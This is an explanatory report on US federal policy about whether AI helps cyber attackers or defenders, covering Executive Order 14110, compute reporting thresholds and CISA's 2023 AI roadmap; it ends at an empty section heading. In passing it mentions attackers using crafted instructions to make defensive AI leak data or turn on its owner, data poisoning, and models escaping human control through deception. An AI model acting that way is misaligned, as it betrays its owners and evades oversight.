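# What US federal policy has said about whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders

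## What the question means and how a government document can answer it

US federal policy on AI and cybersecurity is spread across executive orders, strategies, agency plans and research programs, most of them from 2023 or later. The White House and federal agencies produced them for different purposes, but nearly all touch on whether AI gives more help to people who break into computer systems or to people who protect them. Officials have answered this question in several ways, often implicitly.

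Cyberattacks cause large financial losses that are hard to measure. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a brief from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, puts losses and damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions, and probably above one trillion with indirect costs such as security spending.

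### The offense-defense balance

Many attacks on computer systems begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in how someone set it up. To use the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a method that turns it into access or damage. The software's maker responds with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, and much of the argument about AI depends on that fact.

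The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack computer systems compared with defending them, at a given state of technology. Withers measures it chiefly by the ratio of resources each side needs to succeed, and adds that it differs between pairs of opponents. Even with the same technology, the balance is very different for a large bank facing a lone criminal than for a small-town water utility facing a foreign intelligence service. Any single answer for the whole country is therefore an average over cases, some of which may favor attackers and others defenders.

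Specialists have long thought that attackers start with a structural advantage. The usual reason is that an attacker needs to find and exploit only one vulnerability, while a defender has to secure every machine and every way in. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert report from the National Academies, gives this reason again. It is not a federal document, because the Academies are a private body that advises the government and a private fund paid for the study. The attackers' advantage has limits. Withers points to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in which cyberattacks played a modest part although many experts had expected a decisive one. Sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled labor, and armies could not easily time them to fit a war.

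At first, mostly defenders used AI. Once attackers had learned to write malicious programs that change their own code, defenders could no longer rely on lists of known threats and came to depend on machine learning to spot suspicious behavior. Withers judges that up to 2025 AI had, on balance, helped defenders, but gives reasons why frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, might reverse this. One is that the strongest capabilities increasingly require a lot of computation each time someone runs the model. A defender would have to pay for that computation across all its systems, while an attacker can use it only on the part worth attacking. Another is that errors do more harm to defenders, because a faulty AI tool may bring down a defender's own network, while an attacker loses little when a tool fails.

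By June 2026 the National Academies' experts expected AI to favor attackers in the near term. AI can easily reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive employees. It is harder to speed up checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches, because people have to do this work carefully across many connected systems. Over a longer period, the experts thought the advantage could shift to defenders, who can use AI to constantly inspect and repair their systems, drawing on inside knowledge that attackers cannot easily copy. One co-author told ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that the attacker has the near-term advantage. Another, Giovanni Vigna, emphasized the possible longer-term shift in the National Academies' press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, but said it depends on investment and collaboration.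 Both statements can be true because they concern different periods, and much of the apparent disagreement about AI and cybersecurity is also about timing. The remaining disagreement cannot yet be settled with data, since the National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI systems attack or defend.

### Three questions that look like one

"AI and cybersecurity" covers three subjects: using AI to attack computer systems, using it to defend them, and attacking AI systems themselves. The National Academies' experts organized their study along these lines. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, divides the field similarly from the defender's side. Under NIST's division, organizations should build AI into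 their systems safely, defend themselves with it, and thwart attackers who use it.

Only the first two subjects bear directly on the offense-defense balance. An agency can spend money on protecting AI models from tampering without taking a position on whether attackers or defenders gain more from using them. The third subject can still affect the other two, because every AI tool a defender installs must also be defended. CSIS describes attackers who use cleverly worded instructions to make a defensive AI system reveal confidential information or work against its owner, and others who corrupt the data the system relies on. An official who writes that AI "poses cybersecurity risks" may therefore mean that AI helps attackers or that AI systems are poorly protected, and these problems have different remedies.

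### How AI can speed up both sides and still leave systems more exposed

The balance depends on more than the quality of each side's tools, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker and a defender both find the same flaw on day 0. Before AI, the attacker takes 30 days to build an exploit. The defender takes 15 days to write a patch and another 30 to install it on every machine, finishing on day 45. The exposure lasts 15 days, from day 30 to day 45, when the attacker has a working exploit and some machines have no patch.

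If both sides then use AI, the exploit takes 2 days and writing the patch takes 1, but installation still takes 30 because it depends on testing, maintenance schedules and people. The defender finishes on day 31, so the exposure grows to 29 days.

| Invented case | Exploit ready | Patch ready | Installation complete | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | day 30 | day 15 | day 45 | 15 days |
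| With AI | day 2 | day 1 | day 31 | 29 days |
| With AI, defender starts 29 days earlier | day 2 | 28 days before day 0 | day 2 | none |

AI made the attacker and the defender each fifteen times faster at the tasks it helped with, so in that sense it was neutral. The defender still lost ground because installing the patch took most of the defender's time, and AI did not speed that up. The length of exposure is the time to write the patch plus the time to install it, minus the time to build the exploit and any head start the defender has, and it cannot fall below zero. With AI, the patch takes 1 day to write and 30 days to install, and the exploit takes 2 days to build, so the exposure is 1 + 30 − 2 = 29 days. A 29-day head start for the defender reduces it to zero. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 followed this reasoning and sought to give defenders a head start.

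By the same formula, cutting patch installation time from 30 days to 1 would also remove the exposure, without any head start. Writing patches even faster would save at most one day.

However, the head start lasts only until the attacker learns of the flaw, and a published patch shows a competent attacker where to look. If the defender in the last row of the table releases the patch 28 days before day 0 and the attacker learns of the flaw from it, the attacker has an exploit 2 days later. Installation still has 28 days to run at that point, so nearly all of the exposure returns. Real cases are more complicated, since installation proceeds machine by machine and some machines never receive the patch. But the example shows that "AI helps defenders write patches" and "AI leaves systems more exposed" can both be true.

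### Stated views, implied views and legal weight

A government document's stated view of the offense-defense balance is what it says about whether AI helps attackers or defenders. Its implied view is the belief that its orders, spending or restrictions presuppose, whether or not the document states it. For example, a president's request that companies hold back a powerful model while selected defenders use it makes little sense unless immediate release would help attackers more, at least for a while. An agency that pays for software to write patches presumably thinks slow patch-writing is part of the problem.

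Funding for AI-based defense could reflect a belief that AI favors defenders or, equally, a fear that defenders without AI will fall hopelessly behind. Often a reader can tell which only from the surrounding text or the other measures.

Documents also differ in what they require. An executive order is an instruction from the president that binds executive branch agencies, and it has the force of law when it rests on the Constitution or a statute. It applies to private companies only where Congress has given the president power over them, or indirectly through the terms of government contracts. It cannot authorize spending that Congress has not funded, and the next president can revoke it on taking office.

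A national strategy sets priorities but creates no legal duties by itself; it takes effect when agencies turn it into rules, budgets or contracts. An agency roadmap is weaker still, since it only plans the agency's own work and its leaders may revise or abandon it. The rules of a research prize bind only the agency that offers it and the teams that enter. But a prize can be better evidence than a strategy of what officials believe, because the agency has committed money to a particular guess about what technology can do.

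A few institutions recur throughout this report. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would seriously harm the country. It can also order civilian federal agencies to take cybersecurity measures by issuing binding operational directives. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and protects national security systems, so it has an interest in both attack and defense. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The Commerce Department contains NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The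 National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House. The Hill's *US ‘unprepared’ to defend against new AI threats, report finds* recounts that an earlier commission on cyber defense recommended creating the post, and Congress adopted the recommendation in an annual defense bill.

### Federal statements from 2016 to 2021

The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on October 12, 2016. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described it as a survey of the technology, its uses and the policy questions it raised. Cybersecurity took up less than a page. The report said AI would play a growing part "for both defensive (reactive) measures and offensive (proactive) measures", but it discussed defense almost exclusively. It said that automating the work of scarce experts might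 bring strong security to many more systems at much lower cost, and cited DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that summer between autonomous systems that found and patched flaws. It also noted that AI systems themselves needed protection. The passage did not mention criminals or foreign states using AI to attack. Although the report said AI would serve both sides, its focus on defense implied a much more hopeful view.

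Officials in the first Trump administration came closer to naming the balance itself. In June 2019, subcommittees of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates research policy, held a workshop in Maryland. Staff from the NSA, DARPA and Homeland Security met researchers from universities and companies such as Google. The published summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), from the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), states that AI techniques "could change the current asymmetric defender-versus-adversary balance in cybersecurity". It doesn't specify which side would gain, but the next lines describe systems that detect attacks and respond as fast as the network carries data, in seconds rather than the days or weeks analysts had needed. Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence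 Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020) lists defenses against attackers who use AI among the organizers' goals. The workshop did not commit the government to anything, and the participants put a "prescriptive task list" outside the scope of their work.

The gloomiest early statements came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. The executive summary of its *Final Report* (March 2021) said that AI was deepening the threat of cyberattacks from Russia, China and others, and that facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI was "an invitation to disaster". Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, argued in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that the country could not defend itself without "ubiquitous AI capabilities".

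This case for AI-based defense rests on alarm, and the commissioners did not expect such defense to be enough. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of the NSCAI report, says that "AI can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure", such as outdated equipment and medical devices. The commissioners wanted Congress to repair that infrastructure first, and agencies to install the sensors and run the realistic tests that AI defenses would need. They discussed AI systems separately, as "a new target for attack", and cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

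The commission could only make recommendations, but Congress adopted some of them. Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security* reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 included more than 19.

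## Executive Order 14110 and its cyber provisions, October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the 36-page text printed in the Federal Register, covers immigration, civil rights and labor as well as security. Its cyber provisions are mostly in sections 3 and 4. They require companies to report on AI that could help attackers and two departments to try out AI that could help defenders. The order does not compare the help AI could give each side.

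### A definition built on misuse

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and escaping human control through deception. Its cyber example is enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of target.

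"Dual-use" usually describes something with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the order's definition lists only harmful ones. Finding vulnerabilities automatically is as useful to defenders as to attackers, and section 4.3(b) calls for tests of AI in the "discovery and remediation" of vulnerabilities in government software. The order therefore treats the same ability as both a danger and a potential benefit, depending on what people do with the vulnerabilities they find.

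A model meets the definition even if its maker has added safeguards against dangerous uses. Section 4.6 warns that when a company posts a model's weights on the internet, people who download them may be able to remove the safeguards. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits of such releases and report back within 270 days, but he did not restrict the releases.

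### What developers and cloud companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and failures. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had run on certain dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits.

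Companies that had not run such tests had no results to report. Section 4.2(a) gives Commerce no power to stop a release. The order also does not require companies to "prove" that their most powerful systems are safe before anyone can use them, although Biden said they would have to in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023).

Companies also needed to know whether the duty applied to them, and nobody can test a model's abilities before building it. The order therefore set a threshold based on compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Until Commerce defined something better, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia A100, a chip designed for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Ten thousand of these chips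 would need about 53 weeks to reach the threshold.

Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The drafters evidently thought a small, specialized model could be dangerous in biology. They set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on code, so a small model specialized in hacking could have stayed outside the reporting system.

In Section 4.2(c), Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model with abilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Providers would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Until Commerce worked out which models had such abilities, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26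 operations and trained on a cluster of linked computers with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days. The aim was to track potential attackers, but the interim test measured only the size of the training run and the equipment.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would report any training run planned for the next six months that exceeded the threshold, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It acknowledged that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models.

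*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which appeared the month after the order was revoked, reports that no known model had yet passed 10^26 operations. While the order was in force, the threshold therefore applied to companies' plans for future models but to no known model.

### AI as a weak point in infrastructure

Section 4.3(a) covers the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure. Agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and banking had to assess these risks within 90 days and at least once a year after that, including how AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Homeland Security had 180 days to work NIST's general guidance on AI risk into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and other officials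 were then to take steps toward making parts of those guidelines compulsory.

These instructions mostly concern AI systems as targets or as sources of failure, so they do not amount to a judgment that AI helps attackers. For example, a power company that installs an unreliable AI controller has a new weakness even if no attacker ever uses AI.

### The two pilots

The order's most hopeful statement about cybersecurity is the opening of section 4.3(b), which aims "to capitalize on AI's potential to improve United States cyber defenses". The section made the Defense Department responsible for national security systems and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for the rest of the government's systems. Each had 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to complete a pilot project using AI, "such as large-language models", to help find and fix vulnerabilities in important government software and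 networks. Each then had until July 26 to report to the president's national security adviser on the vulnerabilities it had found and fixed and the lessons learned.

The Defense Department seems to have missed the April deadline for its pilot. Two days after the deadline, the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that Defense had "made progress" on the pilot, while Homeland Security had already "piloted different tools". By July both departments had reported their findings, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment on AI* (2024), which gave no results from the Defense pilot.

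CISA ran the civilian pilot from late 2023 to early 2024 as part of its work under the order. It published a roadmap for that work in November 2023 and summarized the pilot's results in a fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. The team wanted to know whether products that use AI detect vulnerabilities better than products that do not. It focused on newer kinds of AI products, such as those built on large language models, and considered only products available by December 31, 2023. The team chose a task with a clear definition of accuracy and a service that CISA already offered. It tested the tools in real security assessments of federal networks and in a controlled environment.

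The gains were modest. CISA concluded that AI was most useful as a supplement to existing detection tools rather than a replacement for them. In some cases analysts needed a lot of time to learn the new features, for an improvement that "may be negligible." Some tools also behaved unpredictably and were hard to troubleshoot, which fits Withers's argument that errors hurt defenders more than attackers.

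The fact sheet names no products and gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were or which tools produced them. Biden asked whether AI could help find and fix vulnerabilities, but CISA's question and published findings covered only finding them. Where installing patches takes most of a defender's time, even an excellent detector does little to shorten the exposure unless it finds flaws well before attackers do. The pilot is even weaker evidence about the offense-defense balance, because CISA did not measure what attackers could do with the same products. It does show that defenders could not expect large improvements just from buying the AI tools on sale at the end of 2023. Federal testers have since examined much more capable models.

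### Whether the order takes a side

The order requires companies to report on the risk of AI-enabled cyber attacks and agencies to measure it. Besides the reporting rules, under section 4.1 NIST must start work on benchmarks for harmful AI abilities, including those in cybersecurity. Section 4.7 requires guidelines on reviewing federal data before release, in case the data could help someone build "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". The order also requires two departments to test AI's potential for defense. Since Biden placed continuing duties on companies because of attack but ordered only two short trials for defense, a reader might conclude that the drafters thought AI favored attackers.

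The measures do not support that conclusion. An official who was sure that AI would help defenders more would still want to know what the strongest models could do in the wrong hands, and would still run pilots to learn how agencies should use them. An official who was sure that AI would help attackers more would order the same reports and pilots, and might well go further, for example by limiting the release of weights or keeping the strongest models from the public, neither of which Biden did. His measures are consistent with either belief, and perhaps make most sense for a government that had not yet decided between them.

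The difference in treatment is also partly due to the law. The statute Biden used to demand information from companies affected what he could ask of them, but he needed no such statute to have his own departments test software.

The reporting rules imply that AI could help attackers a great deal, and the pilots imply that it might help defenders enough to justify a trial. The order contains no claim about which effect is larger.

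Biden came closer to making one in his speech at the signing. He said that AI could make it easier for hackers to exploit vulnerabilities, and that he was therefore directing Defense and Homeland Security to develop "game-changing cyber protections". He said these would make computers and critical infrastructure more secure than they were that day. The NSCAI had made the same alarmed case for AI-based defense in 2021, but Biden added a promise that security would improve overall. That promise went well beyond the instruction he was describing, which was to run a pilot, and CISA's results gave the promise little support.

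The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 describes both effects more fully. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that AI already helped security software detect and respond to attacks faster, and that dual-use foundation models could let such software combat more kinds of attack. It also warned that foreign adversaries or criminals might use the same models to threaten national defense. It did not weigh these effects against each other either. In announcing the rule, the bureau said the reports would help ensure that AI systems could withstand cyberattacks and had a limited risk of misuse, again combining the protection of AI systems with the separate problem of attackers who use them.

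### Objections to the compute threshold

Regulators care about training compute only as a sign of what a model can do. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to this use of compute. The researcher Sara Hooker had already questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk, and argued that any threshold may quickly become obsolete. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives one reason: better data, better optimization and new designs can all make a model more capable without additional compute.

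Heim and Koessler, who defend the threshold, accept much of this. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26, the reporting threshold.

They defend the threshold as only an initial filter. Compute is cheap to calculate, a company can estimate it before training starts, and the cost of compliance falls on developers who can afford enormous training runs. Better measures of danger, such as tests of a model's abilities, are not available that early. They therefore argue that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then decide what to do based on the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position, calling compute a "very imperfect proxy" for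 risk but approving of how Biden's order mainly used it.

A company that passed the threshold only had to file reports, which answers the complaint that the government was treating large models as dangerous because of their size. It does less to address the worry about capable models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to update the criteria regularly, but its 2024 proposal kept the threshold at 10^26. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead sets its threshold through a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, as the think tank IAPS explains. Such a benchmark measures the danger much more directly, but it can't be used until there is a model to test.

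### Objections to the legal basis

Biden compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, said the question to settle was where his power over private companies came from. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and historical purpose. It said a law meant for national defense did not fit an order concerned largely with gathering information about AI's possible harms to society.

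Commerce's reply relied on the wording of the act, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. Commerce therefore argued in much of the proposed rule that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms will need dual-use foundation models, and that the government must know whether these models are reliable and secure. It had a legal reason to emphasize the defensive benefits of AI, which is a reason not to read too much into their prominence in the rule.

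Other lawyers found the legal basis plausible. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, listed the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI. According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Biden used only the act's information-gathering provisions, and not its core power to compel companies. On the wording alone, Commerce had the better argument for a survey of the industry, but the critics had a stronger case about the precedent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the AI company Anthropic with the act in 2026, probably meaning that core power. According to Lawfare, Biden's use of the act made it harder for the company to argue that it does not cover AI at all.

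### What was complete and what lapsed

In July 2024, Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) suggested that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had finished most of its tasks. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks by the order's first anniversary, all on schedule. The claim about the schedule is hard to reconcile with the April statement on the Defense pilot.

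On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 by signing Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 actions of the previous administration. The text in the Federal Register (2025) lists 14110 at section 2(ggg). Some accounts wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, an order specifically about AI that Trump signed three days later. Trump confirmed that 14148 had revoked 14110 in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

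The revocation could not undo finished work, but it ended the duties that were supposed to continue.

| Provision | Done before the revocation | What lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports, 4.2(a) | Survey in January 2024; companies reported red-team results, training plans and clusters | The order's demand for continuing reports |
| Foreign training runs, 4.2(c) | Proposed rules, due within 90 days | The instruction to require reports from cloud providers |
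| Infrastructure risks, 4.3(a) | First sector assessments, Treasury report, guidelines for operators, advisory board | Yearly assessments; steps toward compulsory guidelines |
| Pilots, 4.3(b) | Both pilots and both reports | Nothing, since no further pilots were due |

The evidence of completion for the cloud rules is a general statement in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had finished all their 90-day tasks. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the quarterly reporting rule for developers was still only a proposal in mid-November 2024. The order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

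Biden based the cloud provision partly on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump's letter states that this emergency remains in effect, so a president could still invoke it to require reports on foreign training runs, but would have to issue a new order.

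## The CISA roadmap for artificial intelligence, November 2023

On November 14, 2023, two weeks after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, CISA (2023) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*. The plan covered 2023 and 2024 and combined CISA's tasks under the order with others the agency had chosen itself. CISA expected AI to help defenders and also expected attackers to use it, but did not say which side would gain more.

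### Aims, objectives and measures

CISA aimed to promote uses of AI that improve cybersecurity, to protect the nation's AI systems from attack, and to deter attackers from using AI against critical infrastructure. It divided the work into five "lines of effort", each with objectives and a rough way to measure progress.

| Line of effort | Objectives that bear on the offense-defense balance | Measure of progress |
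|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI in CISA's own work | 1.6: test and deploy AI for defense, including to detect vulnerabilities in government software | More responsible uses of AI tools at CISA |
| 2. Assure AI systems | 2.1: assess how adopting AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
| 3. Protect infrastructure from malicious use of AI | 3.1 to 3.3: work with AI companies, share information on AI-driven threats, assess risks to infrastructure | Number of publications and engagements |
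| 4. Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | None | Share of AI guidance written with partners |
| 5. Expand AI expertise | None | More AI expertise among staff |

Objective 1.6 led to the vulnerability pilot, which found only modest gains. Objective 2.1 uses almost the same words as the order to describe the risk that installing AI could make a power company or bank more vulnerable.

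Line 3 is the only one about attackers who use AI, and even there CISA wrote repeatedly about protecting AI systems. Under objective 3.1, it would set up JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which is CISA's channel for planning and sharing information with companies. The group would focus mainly on threats and vulnerabilities "affecting AI systems". CISA also intended exercises on "AI-enhanced attacks" to help it protect AI systems from manipulation or abuse. But protecting AI systems does little to stop attackers who use AI against other targets.

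Objectives 3.2 and 3.3 address the threat more directly, since CISA promised to share information about AI-driven attacks and publish warnings. But nothing in the plan would make attackers less willing to use AI, so "deter" was too strong a word. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, had explained the agency's limits at a hearing on April 27, 2023, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA 2025* (2023). She said that CISA did no law enforcement or intelligence work, that it was not a military agency, and that companies mostly worked with it voluntarily.

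The measures could not show whether attackers or defenders were gaining. If CISA published twenty warnings in a year instead of ten, it would score better on line 3 whether AI-driven attacks had doubled or stopped. The agency acknowledged that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find and said it was developing more specific ones.

CISA also lacked the data for a better measure. Easterly told the House Committee on Homeland Security that any claim that attacks were rising or falling was "completely anecdotal". A new law would require infrastructure operators to report serious incidents, but she did not expect the final rule until September 2025, after the roadmap's period had ended.

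### The argument that AI is software

CISA argued mainly that the security problems of AI resemble those of earlier software, which makers had sold without building in enough security. It therefore recommended "secure by design", as it already did for all software, meaning that makers should build security into a product from the start rather than leave it to customers.

Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, had made the argument in August 2023 in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that AI is "a type of software system" and that its makers should start with existing good practice. For example, they should give vulnerabilities in AI products standard identification numbers, as other software makers do, and include AI models and their data in the inventory of a product's components.

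Lai and Spring's best point concerns attacks that seem unique to AI, such as an image crafted to make security camera software overlook an object. They argued that an attacker who breaks into the ordinary software around the model can change its output too, so a company gains little by hardening its model against trick images if it leaves the rest of the system open. They accepted that trick inputs differ in practice from older attacks, and that AI requires some new practices, such as in managing data.

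This is a good argument about protecting AI systems, but it barely covers attackers who use AI, which Lai and Spring left for a later post. Securing a model against intruders does not prevent a paying customer from using it to write an exploit.

AI may also change the speed and scale of attacks. Withers warns that future AI systems could carry out entire cyberattacks on their own at machine speed. Many security practices assume that people have time to notice an intrusion or test a patch before the damage spreads, and these practices will work less well without that time.

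Secure by design partly answers this objection, because even a very fast attacker needs a flaw to exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has 200 flaws and attackers can exploit 10 of them a year. AI raises their capacity to 100 a year. If the maker had removed nine-tenths of the flaws before shipping, attackers could exploit only the remaining 20. That is far fewer than 100, but still twice as many as they exploited in a year before AI.

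AI could help software makers remove flaws. In its FAQ on the roadmap, CISA suggested using AI to translate old code into "memory-safe" languages, which prevent many common memory errors. Flaws removed this way need no patch later, so the gain for defenders would last. But customers would still have to install the rewritten software.

CISA also had little power over AI makers. It wrote in the roadmap that they "must follow" secure-by-design principles, but in its answers to questions it wrote only that they "are encouraged to" do so.

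*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of slides by a CISA coordinator (Harrison, 2024), presented AI both as software and as a source of sweeping change. One slide is titled "AI is Powerful Software". On another, Harrison wrote that the computing power of large language models was doubling every six months, and that a decade of this would bring a change society had "rarely, if ever, seen". Doubling at that rate for ten years would multiply computing power about a million times. But only one of the four types of risk Harrison listed was attackers' use of AI. The others were leaks of confidential data, unsafe components from suppliers, and inputs that deceive a model.

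### Easterly's warnings

Easterly sounded much more alarmed in public than CISA did in the roadmap. The National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023) reports that she compared AI with nuclear weapons in a talk to journalists on April 3, 2023. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing later that month, she named two "epoch-defining threats and challenges", China and AI. She said that AI would be "the most powerful weapons of this century" and worried that hostile states, terrorists and criminals would use it to create malware and biological weapons. She contrasted the governments that built nuclear weapons and had reasons not to use them with the companies building AI for profit.

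CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the ‘most powerful weapon’* reports that she went further in May 2023. She told a conference at Vanderbilt University that putting speed before security had so far done serious "but not existential" harm, whereas "AI is different".

That is hard to reconcile with the roadmap, which treats AI's security problems as a repeat of old ones, unless the mistakes are the same but the consequences are worse. Easterly did recommend the same remedy as the roadmap, that companies should stop neglecting security for the sake of earlier product releases.

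She was alarmed about how much harm AI could do, a separate question from whether it would help attackers more than defenders. When Representative Carlos Gimenez suggested at the April hearing that the only defense against AI would be AI, she replied that much work was under way on both defense and offense. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, she said the "jury's still out" on whether defense would outmatch offense, as Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. In the press release for the roadmap, CISA's *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she gave roughly equal weight to AI's "immense promise" for cybersecurity and its "enormous risks."

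The agency's answers to questions about the roadmap emphasize AI's help to attackers more than the roadmap does. CISA wrote that AI would help adversaries "inflict harms that today we can only imagine", and that the risks would grow as AI became more capable and easier to obtain. Its examples of how AI could help defenders were more modest: translating code, sorting through reports of threats, and automating incident reporting. CISA still did not compare AI's benefits to attackers with its benefits to defenders.

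Other officials did compare AI's benefits for attackers and defenders. At a conference on February 27, 2024, Rob Silvers, a senior official at Homeland Security, said he had seen more promising defensive uses of AI than actual offensive ones, but that it was still unclear which side would benefit more in the end. Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI judged that the benefits for cybersecurity probably exceeded the threats, but called this "a precarious balance", according to CyberScoop's *Feds say AI favors defenders over attackers in cyberspace — so far* (2024).

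These are among the clearest views from federal officials in this period, but there was little evidence behind them. Security companies advertise their AI products, while criminals and spies hide their methods, so an official who counts visible uses will tend to find more among defenders. Microsoft and OpenAI had better evidence that month. They reported that hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were experimenting with language models but had found only modest uses for them.

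Easterly grew more hopeful about defense. On August 9, 2024, less than two weeks after CISA published the pilot's modest results, she enthusiastically endorsed using AI to find vulnerabilities (Mitchell, 2024, *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*). By October 2025, after leaving office, she was saying that AI could end cybersecurity as it exists today (Friedman, 2025, *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security*). A month later, she cautioned that attackers would also use AI and that "the offence-defence dynamic does not go away", according to FIA, a futures industry trade group.

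CISA had some justification for not saying in 2023 whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect the balance and the character of cyber conflict, and concludes that no single answer covers them all. But the agency could have said which effects it expected to help attackers and which it expected to help defenders, and it did not.

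### Guidelines and a playbook, 2024 and 2025

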